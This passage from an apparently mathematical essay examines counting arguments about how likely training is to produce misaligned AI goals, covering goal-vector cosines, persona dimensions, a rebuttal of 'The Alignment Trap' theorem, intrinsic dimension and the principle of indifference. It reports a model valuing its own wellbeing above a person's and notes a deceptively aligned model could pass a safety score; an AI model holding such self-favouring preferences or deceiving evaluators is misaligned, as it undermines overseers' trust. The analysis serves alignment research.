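The dimension cancels, so the bias determines the value near which the cosine concentrates. High dimension makes the cosine likely to be close to that value. With $r = 0$ the cosine concentrates near 0, as before. With $r = 0.5$, where each weight has the right sign 69% of the time, it concentrates near 0.45. With $r = 2$, where 98% of the signs are right, it concentrates near 0.89.

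The threshold then becomes very sharp. The limit is above 0.9 only if $r$ is greater than about 2.06. The next table shows the share of draws with a cosine of at least 0.9 for one value of $r$ just below 2.06 and one just above it.

| Bias $r$ | Limit of the cosine | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 0.894 | 39% | 13% | 0.01% |
| 2.2 | 0.910 | 80% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

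So a 10% change in the bias can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. In terms of the odds identity, aligned goals in 1,000 dimensions have a measure ratio of about 10^−362 in both rows, but in the second row the preference ratio more than offsets it. The example assumes a strong bias in every feature and gives no reason to expect one, but it shows that high dimension alone does not imply misalignment.

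*Proxi-Antipodes* contains a biased draw of this kind, although it presents the example as a reason for worry. It lists ten human preferences and supposes that developers have an independent 2% chance of accidentally reversing each one. The chance of getting all ten right is 82%, but it would fall to 13% with 100 preferences and to about two in a billion with 1,000. But the cosine stays near 0.96 regardless of the number of preferences, because each reversed preference subtracts from the sum instead of adding to it, which makes the cosine 1 minus twice the fraction reversed.

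Which of these is the better guide depends on how bad a single error is. According to the post, reversing any one item on the list, which includes cancer, hunger and nuclear war, would be monstrous, even though with ten preferences it leaves a cosine of 0.8. In high dimensions, a system also has a cosine of about 0.8 with equal human weights if it gets every sign right but the size of each weight is random, drawn as the absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero. Many people would accept this system, which cares about all the right things in the wrong proportions, but nobody would accept one with the cancer preference reversed, which wants everyone to have cancer. Their cosines are about the same, so no threshold on the cosine can separate them.

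In high dimensions, a goal can be completely wrong on a few features and still have a high cosine with the target. With 100 equally weighted features, a goal that reverses five of them has a cosine of 0.9. If Yudkowsky is right that losing one value can ruin the future, the cap with $t = 0.9$ contains many disastrous goals, and the share of acceptable goals is smaller than the formula gives.

As in the coin-toss example, the result depends on the errors being independent. If training is equally likely to work for every feature ($r = 3$) or fail for every feature ($r = 0$), the cosine is close to either 0.95 or 0. The chance of the good outcome then stays at 50% as dimensions are added.

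### How many dimensions goals vary in

The cap formula needs a value for $d$, and counting every feature someone could list may make it far too high. If goals vary in only $k$ independent directions, and the human goal lies in the space those directions span, then $k$ replaces $d$. Nobody has measured $k$ for the goals of AI systems. The nearest evidence concerns personas, the characters a language model can play.

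In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally) over its answers to get a vector with thousands of entries. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 of these directions covered 70% of the variance among the roles. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the count for each model and compares it with the more than 4,000 dimensions of Gemma's activation space.

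Two other experiments used the same method. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that two components covered 59% of the variance in a language model's representations of 385 personality traits, which lie in a space of 3,584 dimensions. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compared people's and models' judgements about who owns something. It took 14 components to cover 80% of the variance in the models' answers, and 18 to cover the same share in the people's answers.

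The last column below puts each count into the cap formula as if it were the number of dimensions in which goals vary.

| What varies | Components | Variance covered | Share with cosine of at least 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 2 | 59% | 14% |
| Roles, Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 70% | 1.9% |
| Roles, Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 70% | 0.05% |
| Ownership judgements by models | 14 | 80% | 1 in 400,000 |
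| Roles, Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 70% | 1 in 30 million |

With 4,000 dimensions the share would be below 10^−1400, so replacing $d$ by $k$ raises it by more than 1,390 orders of magnitude. This does not necessarily make aligned goals common, since one in 30 million is a very small share.

There are good reasons not to take any of these counts as the value of $k$. A persona is a way of talking, and a model can play a pirate without acquiring a pirate's goals. Lu and colleagues also used another language model to draw up their list of roles, so the list contains characters that people would recognise and omits goals that nobody would think of. Covering 70% of the variance is also a weaker standard than it may seem. The square of a cosine is the fraction of a vector's squared length that lies along a direction, so a description that captures 70% of a role has a cosine of only 0.84 with it, and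 a cosine of 0.9 would require capturing 81%. The ownership result points towards a larger $k$, because judgements about property are only a small part of what people care about and already take more than a dozen components.

A low $k$ can also work against alignment, because if the human goal lies outside the space in which AI goals vary, even the best available goal may be far from it. Frankl and Maehara show that the squared cosine between a fixed line and a random $k$-dimensional subspace follows a beta distribution with mean $k/d$. With $k = 20$ and $d = 4{,}000$, the largest cosine between the human direction and any goal in the subspace is typically about 0.07.

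For models that learn from human writing, the subspace is unlikely to be random in this sense. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* found that the two main components, one for intellectual competence and one for warmth, closely match those that psychologists recovered from human judgements in 1968. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components in Gemma before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, which suggests that the structure comes from the original training text. These findings are evidence that models have the concepts needed to represent human values, but weaker evidence about which values they act on.

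Goals may also vary in every direction, but much more in some than in others. Suppose there are 101 dimensions, and the spread along the human direction is ten times the spread along each of the 100 directions perpendicular to it. About 2% of randomly drawn goals then have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the human direction, compared with fewer than one in 10^37 when the spread is equal in all directions.

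### What the angle depends on

The last example amounts to stretching the space along one axis, which also changes the angle between two fixed goals. For example, two goals that agree about one feature and disagree about another might have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their *inner product*, the sum in the numerator of the cosine, is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Stretching the first axis threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1). The inner product is now 8, each vector has a squared length of 10, and the cosine is 0.8. Shrinking the first axis threefold instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

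Stretching an axis can change the angle between two goals without changing the goals themselves. Changing a feature's units is enough to stretch its axis, since the weight on a sum of money depends on whether it is counted in cents or dollars. An angle therefore has meaning only once we decide how much agreement on each feature counts, which is the choice of an inner product. That choice also determines what "every direction is equally likely" means, because a distribution that is uniform before the stretch is not uniform afterwards.

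Adding a constant can mislead in a similar way. If two reward functions have independent random values in each state, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their cosine is near 0. Adding 2 to every value of both raises the cosine to about 0.8. But in the decision processes researchers usually study, this gives an agent no reason to act differently, because it gets the 2 extra units of reward at every step whatever it does.

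*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance that avoids this second problem. The method first removes constants and certain other changes that never affect the best policy, then takes the correlation between what remains of the two reward functions. *STARC* (2023) explains that this is equivalent to rescaling both functions to the same length and measuring the distance between them, which is in turn equivalent to measuring the angle between them. But the correlation still depends on a *coverage distribution*, which sets how much each possible event counts.

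Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states in which the user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Suppose the user's rewards for A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, and the agent's are 10, 0 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of rewards is 0.98 if all three states count equally, but −1 if A never occurs and only B and C count. Both goals lead to choosing A when it is available, but when it is not, the agent picks C, the state the user likes least.

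The same paper proves that a small distance limits how much reward people lose when an agent optimises the wrong function. The limit is proportional to a factor $K$, which has to be large if the optimised agent encounters some events much more often than they occur in the coverage distribution. An angle measured over ordinary situations may therefore guarantee very little about a system that seeks out extraordinary ones. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the distance gave similar results across a range of coverage distributions, so the choice is not always this critical. But those experiments used small simulated environments, where it is much easier to cover everything that might happen.

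### Whether a goal is a vector

Karwowski and colleagues study finite Markov decision processes, where a goal can be treated as a vector without approximation because a policy's expected return is exactly the inner product of the rewards and the policy's discounted visit frequencies. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, both vectors have $|S||A|$ entries, but policies can differ in only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent ways. With 100 states and 4 actions, for example, 300 of the 400 dimensions can affect behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues discard the dimensions that cannot before measuring the angle between two reward functions, and they prove that this angle is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

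This kind of vector has an entry for each state and action, while the cap model had one for each feature. The longer list can represent goals that are not weighted sums, such as valuing health only if people are also free, but it has far more dimensions. Ten yes-or-no features can combine into 1,024 states, and if each state gets its own random value, the share of goals with a cosine of at least 0.9 falls from 0.008% to below 10^−370. The share falls even though the world is no more complicated, because the second model includes goals that place wildly different values on two states that differ in a single detail, and nearly all of the goals it counts are like that. There is no obvious reason training would produce such goals, so the smaller figure seems a worse guide than the larger one.

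Whether a list of numbers can describe a language model's preferences is an empirical question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They asked each model many times which of two outcomes it would prefer, drawing on a set of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then fitted a utility to each outcome and checked how well the utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the questions were open-ended, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. A vector of utilities thus described these models' choices between given outcomes quite well, but their open-ended choices less well. This does not settle Belrose and Pope's objection,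 since learned habits could produce the same choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' vectors with one another. Two random directions in 500 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The cosines between models rose substantially with scale, and the team suggested that overlapping training data was responsible. So the models' preferences looked more like draws biased towards a shared direction than independent draws from a uniform distribution.

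The biased-draw model lets us estimate that bias without knowing the shared direction. The cosine between two independent draws with the same $r$ is near $r^2/(1+r^2)$, the square of each draw's cosine with the shared direction. For example, if the cosine between two models is 0.8, each model's cosine with the shared direction is about 0.89.

The direction the models share may differ from the direction of human values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If the shared direction has a cosine of 0.7 with human values, and individual models deviate from it randomly, then a model with a cosine of 0.89 to the shared direction has a cosine of about 0.63 to human values. The more dimensions there are, the more likely the model's cosine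 is to be close to that figure.

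## Sets of zero or tiny volume, and whether training can reach them

A spherical cap can be extremely small, but its volume is never zero. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that safe AI systems have a volume of exactly zero in weight space, so training will never reach one. The volume claim is false, and even if it were true, it would not follow that training can never reach a safe system.

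### Equations and inequalities

A set can contain infinitely many points and still have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. In the two-weight perceptron, the networks whose weights are exactly equal form the diagonal of the square, so they take up zero area. The networks whose weights differ by less than 0.01 form a strip along the diagonal that covers 1% of the smaller square.

Each independent equation removes a dimension. A set defined by $k$ of them has *codimension* $k$, and its volume is zero whenever $k$ is at least 1. Inequalities usually don't reduce the dimension. Suppose that $f(w)$ measures how much harm a network with weights $w$ does, that $f$ varies continuously with the weights, and that "safe" means $f(w) < c$. A safe network is below $c$ by some margin, so it stays safe under any small enough change to its weights. The safe set therefore contains a small ball around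 each safe network, and a ball has positive volume. Mathematicians call a set *open* if it contains such a ball around each of its points. The condition $f(w) \le c$ gives a *closed* set, which includes its boundary and has positive volume if at least one network satisfies $f(w) < c$.

There are two exceptions. If harm can't be negative, "harm of at most 0" is equivalent to the equation "harm = 0", so the safe set may be thin (though not if harm stays at 0 over a whole range of outputs). Infinitely many inequalities can also shrink a set to zero volume. For example, 0 is the only number whose size is below 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The second exception doesn't apply to a language model with a limit on prompt length, because the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous.

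*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that, for networks with smooth activation functions, the weight settings with zero loss form a smooth surface, if there are any, possibly after a tiny change to the data. The surface's codimension equals the number of training examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends this to networks with several outputs per example, where the codimension is the number of examples times the number of outputs. With a million weights, 10,000 images and ten outputs per image, the surface has 900,000 dimensions and therefore zero volume in the space of weights. Developers routinely train networks toward such surfaces. They don't have to land exactly on one, because any loss threshold above zero gives a region around it with positive volume.

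### The theorem in "The Alignment Trap"

Yao's theorem is about networks of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. It states that the weight settings that make such a network robustly safe have measure zero. A network is robustly safe if no input, and nothing within distance $\epsilon$ of an input, leads to a catastrophic output.

A network with one unit refutes this. Suppose it takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $a \cdot \max(0, wx + b)$, and any output above 1 is catastrophic. If $a$, $w$ and $b$ are all between −0.5 and 0.5, the output never exceeds 0.5. Only an input at least 2 units outside the permitted range could cause a catastrophe, so these networks are robustly safe for any $\epsilon$ up to 2. They fill an eighth of the space if all three parameters can range from −1 to 1. If safety is required only for inputs within the permitted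 range, 98.6% of the space is safe.

This network does nothing useful, but the theorem doesn't require a network to be useful, and the same reasoning applies to capable networks. If a capable network is safe with a margin, so are all its near neighbours. Yao's geometry doesn't help determine whether any capable network is safe with a margin.

The proof sketch starts from the fact that the boundary between safe and unsafe regions has fewer dimensions than the space. But the regions themselves can still have volume, just as a country has an area although its border has none. The sketch's next claim, that a small change to the weights can always turn a safe network into an unsafe one, is true only for networks on the boundary.

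The longer proof in the appendix makes the same mistake. It assumes that the safe set has positive volume. A standard theorem then implies that there is a safe network with safe networks filling nearly all of any sufficiently small ball around it. Yao changes this network's weights in the direction that reduces its safety margin. If the margin was exactly $\epsilon$, any such step makes the network unsafe. If it was larger, Yao writes that one can still choose a step that takes it below $\epsilon$, but that step may have to be long. For example, if the margin exceeds $\epsilon$ by 2 and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, every network within a distance of 2 is still safe.

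Even if every small ball did contain an unsafe network, there would be no contradiction. Every interval of the number line contains fractions, yet the numbers that are not fractions account for its whole length. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), a follow-up from July 2025, claims that any useful system of a very general kind has a "dense set of instabilities". A dense set comes arbitrarily close to every point, but like the fractions it can have zero volume, so density alone does not determine how often a system will fail.

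*The Alignment Trap* also tries to extend its results from perfect safety to any positive error tolerance. The proof treats the networks that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. This is backwards, because a looser tolerance admits more networks. For example, suppose a network has a single weight between −1 and 1, and its error is the absolute value of that weight. Only a weight of 0 is perfect, and that point has zero length, but a tolerance of 0.01 admits 1% of the range.

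Yao's own experiment also contradicts the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%, or about one in 270) had a hazard probability below 1%. If the set of such policies had zero volume, the sample would have contained none. The result supports the weaker claim that policies this safe are rare, although Yao presents it as support for the theorem. The paper argues elsewhere that high-impact systems need an error rate below one in a billion. The experiment did not measure the share of policies that meet that standard, which could be far smaller.

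### Counting safe functions

The same paper has a separate argument that counts functions instead of measuring volume. There are $2^{2^m}$ functions that assign a yes or a no to every combination of $m$ binary digits. If only one of them is safe, the safe share is $2^{-2^m}$, which for $m = 10$ is about 10^−308.

The arithmetic is right if $m$ is the number of digits in each input. But in Yao's definition of a network's expressiveness, $m$ is the number of whole inputs on which the network can produce any pattern of answers. There are $2^m$ such patterns, so the share for $m = 10$ would be one in 1,024.

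The assumption that exactly one function is safe matters more. Yao's example is the function that always outputs 0, and if that were the only safe function, no useful system could be safe. If safety instead fixes the answers to $k$ particular inputs and leaves the rest free, the share of functions that are safe is $2^{-k}$, however many other inputs there are. The network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied takes seven yes-or-no values, so it has 128 possible inputs.

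| Answers that safety fixes (of 128) | Share of functions that are safe |
| --- | --- |
| 128 | 3 × 10^−39 |
| 50 | 9 × 10^−16 |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% |

Safe functions can still be rare, because the number of dangerous inputs may grow with the total number of inputs. With 20 binary digits there are about a million inputs, and if safety fixes the answer to 1% of them, the share of functions that are safe is about 10^−3157. So Yao's broader intuition, that safe behaviour can be a tiny fraction of possible behaviour, holds despite the errors in the proofs.

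### Why training can reach a thin set

According to Yao's second geometric theorem, a training path will almost surely never meet the safe set. The theorem relies on three assumptions: the safe set has codimension above 1, training starts at a random point, and generic paths do not meet sets with codimension above 1. Together, these come close to assuming the conclusion. Zero volume alone would not be enough, since a plane separating the two ends of a room has zero volume, yet anyone who walks from one end to the other crosses it.

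A thread stretched across a room has codimension 2, and a fly on a random path will almost surely miss it. Gradient descent can move toward the thread if the loss decreases in that direction. Suppose the room has coordinates $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the thread is the line where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both 0, and the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $w_1$ and $w_2$ by 0.8. After 50 steps, the distance to the thread is about one 70,000th of the starting distance, wherever training began.

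Yao's reasoning would also prove that training cannot fit data, since the zero-loss surface usually has a codimension in the thousands. But to fit data, training only has to get close to that surface.

A larger example shows how training can quickly reach a set of tiny volume. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, and safety requires each of 100 weighted sums of them to fall in a window that covers 1% of that sum's range. If the sums vary independently and evenly over their ranges, the safe share is 0.01^100, or 10^−200, and random search is hopeless. Now suppose the loss is the sum of the squared distances from the middle of each window, and the 100 sums correspond to perpendicular directions in weight space. Gradient descent then shrinks all 100 distances at once. If each step multiplies them by 0.8, 24 steps bring every sum into its window from any starting point in the ranges. With 1,000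 such conditions, the safe share would be 10^−2000, but 24 steps would still be enough.

This holds only if the loss measures every condition. If it leaves out ten of the 100, gradient descent never moves the network in those ten directions. The tiny volume then matters again, because the chance that a random start gets all ten right is 10^−20.

The most serious argument in Yao's paper is about this gap, and it needs no geometry. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for good behaviour, and Yao argues that they therefore cannot supply examples of all the rules either. That is a good reason to expect that some conditions will be missing from the loss. If the missing conditions were independent of the measured ones, as in my example of perpendicular sums, training would leave them unmet. If both depend on the same features of the network, training on the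 90 measured conditions will move the other ten as well, possibly in the right direction. Language models write grammatical sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, so at least some rules carry over to cases that the loss never measured.

### Random slices

Researchers can study how reachable a set is, separately from its volume, by restricting training to a random slice of weight space. They pick a starting point $w_0$ and $d$ random directions, and let training move the weights only along those directions. In the example with 100 conditions, a slice with 100 dimensions gives 100 equations in 100 unknowns, which have exactly one solution for almost every choice of directions. So almost every slice with 1% of the dimensions meets the safe set, even though the set's share is 10^−200.

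Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion* that a random $d$-dimensional slice meets any flat set of codimension $k$ with probability 1 if $d$ is at least $k$, and with probability 0 if $d$ is smaller.

However, the solution in the slice may be far from the start. For the example with 10,000 weights, the next table compares the typical distance from the start to that solution with the distance to the nearest solution in the full space.

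| Dimensions of the slice | Distance to the solution, as a multiple of the shortest |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 150 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

Distance matters because real solution sets may not extend forever. Araya and colleagues show that a slice with fewer dimensions than the space can miss any bounded set. In three dimensions, a random line almost surely hits a given infinite plane. The surface of a ball also has two dimensions, but a random line or plane can miss it.

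### Gordon's escape theorem

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, use a theorem by Yehoram Gordon to account for the distance between the starting point and the set of low-loss networks. They first project the set onto a unit sphere around the starting point, which gives the patch of "sky" the set covers from there. They compare the problem to looking in a random direction at night and hoping to see the moon, which is more likely the closer one is to it.

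The theorem measures the size of the patch $S$ by its *Gaussian width*:

$$w(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x,y \in S}\,\langle g, x - y\rangle$$

Here $g$ is a list of $D$ independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and the formula averages how far $S$ extends along $g$. For a solid ball of radius 1 with $n$ dimensions, the width is about $\sqrt{n}$, so the squared width behaves like a number of dimensions. Write $k = D - d$ for the number of dimensions that a random slice lacks. If $k$ is greater than $w(S)^2$, the slice misses the patch with a probability of at least

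$$1 - 3.5\exp\!\left[-\frac{\left(k/\sqrt{k+1} - w(S)\right)^2}{18}\right]$$

Slices therefore begin to hit the patch at about $D - w(S)^2$ dimensions. A spherical cap, made up of the points whose cosine with a fixed direction is at least $t$, has a squared width of about $(1-t^2)D$, which puts the threshold at about $t^2D$. With $D = 10{,}000$ and $t = 0.1$, the cap's share of the sphere is about 6 × 10^−24, but the threshold is only 100 dimensions. The change around the threshold is so sharp that a random slice with 60 dimensions meets the cap about 0.1% of the time, and one with 150 dimensions about 99.9% of the time.

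For any closed set, the theorem guarantees that a slice below the threshold misses the set. Above the threshold, it guarantees a hit only if the set is convex on the sphere, meaning roughly that it has no dents or gaps. For other sets, the slice is only sure to hit the convex region that encloses the set. The low-loss regions of real networks need not be convex, so experiments have to show that the hits occur.

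Larsen and colleagues trained three small image classifiers, with about 20,000 to 270,000 weights, in random slices of many sizes. As the dimension of the slice grew, the chance of reaching a given accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1 when the dimension was still a small fraction of the number of weights. Higher accuracy required more dimensions. High accuracy required fewer dimensions when they first trained the full network for 4, 8 or 16 steps and took a slice through that point. They also built slices from the main directions of a complete training run, and these needed only 20 to 60 dimensions for full accuracy, but finding those directions requires training the whole network first.

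To explain the effect of distance, the team worked out the case of a bowl-shaped loss. If the low-loss region extends a distance $r_i$ along axis $i$, and training starts at a distance $R$ from the bottom, the squared width of the patch is roughly at least

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}$$

Suppose the region has almost no tolerance along 100 of 10,000 axes and extends equally far along the others. If it extends ten times as far as its distance from the start, slices need at most about 200 dimensions to reach it, by this estimate. If it extends only as far as that distance, they need at most about 5,000. A low threshold is therefore a sign that the low-loss region is very wide in most directions as seen from the start, but such a region can still have almost no volume.

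### Intrinsic dimension and small updates

Training in random slices goes back to *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). The paper gradually enlarged the slice on image classification and reinforcement learning tasks, and called the dimension at which solutions first appeared the problem's *intrinsic dimension*. Araya and colleagues gave intrinsic dimension an exact definition, the smallest dimension at which a random slice is certain to meet the solution set.

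They also calculated the intrinsic dimension for a "student" network that has to reproduce a smaller "teacher" network exactly. If both have one hidden layer of ReLU units and take $D$ input numbers, and the teacher has $R$ units and the student $M$, the intrinsic dimension is between $R(D-2)+M$ and $R(D+1)+M$. With 100 inputs, 10 teacher units and 1,000 student units, the student has 102,000 weights and the intrinsic dimension is between 1,980 and 2,010. The exact solutions have zero volume, but a random slice with 2% of the dimensions is certain to contain one. The theorem does not cover whether gradient descent would find it there.

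For language models, the interesting slices go through a model already trained on a large body of text. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta adapted RoBERTa, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They trained just 200 numbers, which a random projection spread over all the weights, and got 90% of the performance of full training. Larger models tended to need fewer of these numbers.

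Later work has cut the number much further. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights. Its accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. These results came from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Training the model to imitate worked solutions gave only 83% with 13 numbers. The team hypothesizes that imitation forces a model to store many irrelevant details of each solution, while a reward picks out what matters.

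The method in this experiment recombines the dominant directions of the model's existing weight matrices, so the slice was not random in the sense of Gordon's theorem. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can specify at most 2^208 (about 4 × 10^62) different models, while the odds of drawing even the tiny Pythia 31M at random are one in 10^360,000,000, so nearly all of the search must have taken place before the final training began. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics. Llama models improved less than Qwen from updates of the same size, and Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems.

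*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found a comparable result for safety training. It restricted the change in each weight matrix it trained to rank one, the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. In a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, this was enough for the best results on both safety and reasoning. This restriction is less severe than training only 13 numbers, since a rank-one update to Llama3-8B still involves about 3 million. The safety score also measures behaviour, so a deceptively aligned model could do well on it. And a rank-one change can be undone by another rank-one change, so returning to the unsafe model takes an equally small change.

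## How the choice of measure changes the answer

AND fills 28% of the smaller square of perceptron weights and 7% of the larger one. If we know nothing about how someone chose the weights, it is hard to say which figure, if either, to use. The traditional rule for such cases, the *principle of indifference*, is to give possibilities equal probability when no known reason favours one over another. For a die, this correctly gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6.

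Counting arguments rely on this principle, or something like it, to get from "there are more models of this kind" to "training will probably produce one". But there is often more than one way to list the possibilities, and the principle can give a different answer for each.

### The chord and the cube factory

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in the late 1880s. It starts with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If we pick a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle), how likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides?

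- Choose the two ends of the chord at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
- Choose a radius at random, then a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
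- Choose a point inside the circle at random and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies within half a radius of the centre, and that region has a quarter of the circle's area. The answer is 1/4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a simpler example, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every side length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. Cubes with sides of at most half a foot have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if every face area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8.

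More generally, an even spread over the $p$-th power of the length gives $(1/2)^p$, so a suitable positive $p$ can produce any answer between 0 and 1. With $p = 1{,}000$, the probability of a small cube is about 10^−301, though nothing about the factory has changed.

### Rejecting the principle

One response is to abandon the principle of indifference, as *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* does. Belrose and Pope point out that the outcomes of coins and dice are equally likely only because people design them that way. Even for a die, the principle gives wrong answers if we divide the possibilities differently. A falling die turns about three axes, and if every final orientation were equally likely, dice would sometimes come to rest on a corner. A very coarse division ("either it happens or it doesn't") gives every event a probability of 50%.

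Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant has the same degree of belief in an outcome as in each of its parts, but the probabilities of the parts have to add up to the probability of the outcome. Other critics would represent ignorance by a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1.

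The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that rejecting the principle would discard too much. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) notes that James Clerk Maxwell used the principle to predict the viscosity of gases, and that experiments later confirmed his prediction, which had seemed to contradict common sense.

Physics shows that the right way to divide the possibilities can depend on facts we have to discover. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If we treat the particles as distinct, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them. Swapping two photons does not make a new arrangement, so photons have only three, and they share a state in two of them. Two electrons can never share a state. If the arrangements are equally likely, the probability of sharing a state is therefore 1/2, 2/3 or 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody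 could have worked out in advance which count applies to which particle.

### Requiring the answer to stay the same

Jaynes's own proposal was to apply indifference to whole problems instead of events. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the size or position of the circle, so if it has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on either. Let $R$ be the circle's radius and $r$ the distance from its centre to the chord's midpoint. If the distribution of midpoints has to look the same in every direction and for smaller circles with the same centre, its density must have the form

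$$f(r) = \frac{q\,r^{q-2}}{2\pi R^q}$$

for some positive constant $q$. The probability of a long chord is then $(1/2)^q$. This rules out the method that gave 1/3, whose density has a different form, but $q = 1$ gives 1/2 and $q = 2$ gives 1/4. If the distribution also has to stay the same when the circle moves slightly to one side, $q$ must be 1. Jaynes and a colleague tested the result by tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chords from 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution.

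Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects that Jaynes's solution answers a narrower question than Bertrand's. A straw that crosses one circle also crosses its neighbours, so the chords of different circles are linked, but Bertrand's question involves no such link. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, goes further and derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries by assuming different ways of selecting the chord. On this view, Jaynes's argument described the tossing of straws from the start, so the straws did not confirm an abstract argument about chords. Drory's objection seems to refute the idea that symmetry can replace knowledge of how the chord is selected.

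Jaynes also admitted that the method does not clearly apply to some problems. Suppose a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if we assume an even spread over the proportion of wine, but 1/3 if we assume an even spread over the ratio of water to wine. Jaynes suggested that such a problem may have too many symmetries for any distribution to satisfy.

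### Applying indifference only to basic variables

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2009) applies the principle of indifference only at the most basic level of explanation. Suppose scientists have created a conscious brain in one of four million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful and 50,000 pleasant. The chance of pain is one in three if pain, pleasure and neutral feeling are treated as equally likely, but 2.5% if the physical states are. Huemer prefers 2.5% because the physical state determines the feeling.

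Another of Huemer's examples is closer to machine learning. An unknown process produces A or B on each trial and has produced A every time so far. If all sequences of As and Bs are equally likely, the next result is A with probability 1/2, however long the run. If instead every value of the underlying chance of A is equally likely, after $n$ As in a row the next result is A with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 99% after 98 As. Huemer chooses the second distribution because the underlying chance explains the sequence.

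A network's answers to all possible inputs also form a sequence. If every function is equally likely, the network's answers to the training inputs carry no information about its other answers, so learning from examples is impossible. A distribution over weights avoids this problem because the same weights produce all the answers. Huemer's rule therefore favours counting weights over counting functions.

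Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, raises two difficulties for the rule. First, it is unclear how it applies to the cube factory, where neither length nor volume obviously explains the other. Second, the same level of explanation can be divided up in several ways. In Huemer's example, the chance of A might change over time, and if every way it could change is equally likely, past results are again no evidence about the next one.

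Applied strictly to networks, the rule also goes further than weights. Final weights have causes of their own, including the initial weights, the data and the order of the training batches. A random-number generator typically supplies the initial weights and the order, and developers know its distribution because they chose it. At that level, the principle of indifference has little left to do. (Belrose and Pope, who don't accept Huemer's rule, argue that it would not license counting goals either, because an AI's behaviour is more basic than its goals.)

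### A network with four functions

A network with one input $x$, which is 0 or 1, shows how much the measure matters. The network outputs 1 if $wx + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy $x$ and reverse $x$. Two of the four are constant, so a uniform measure over functions gives the constant functions a share of 1/2.

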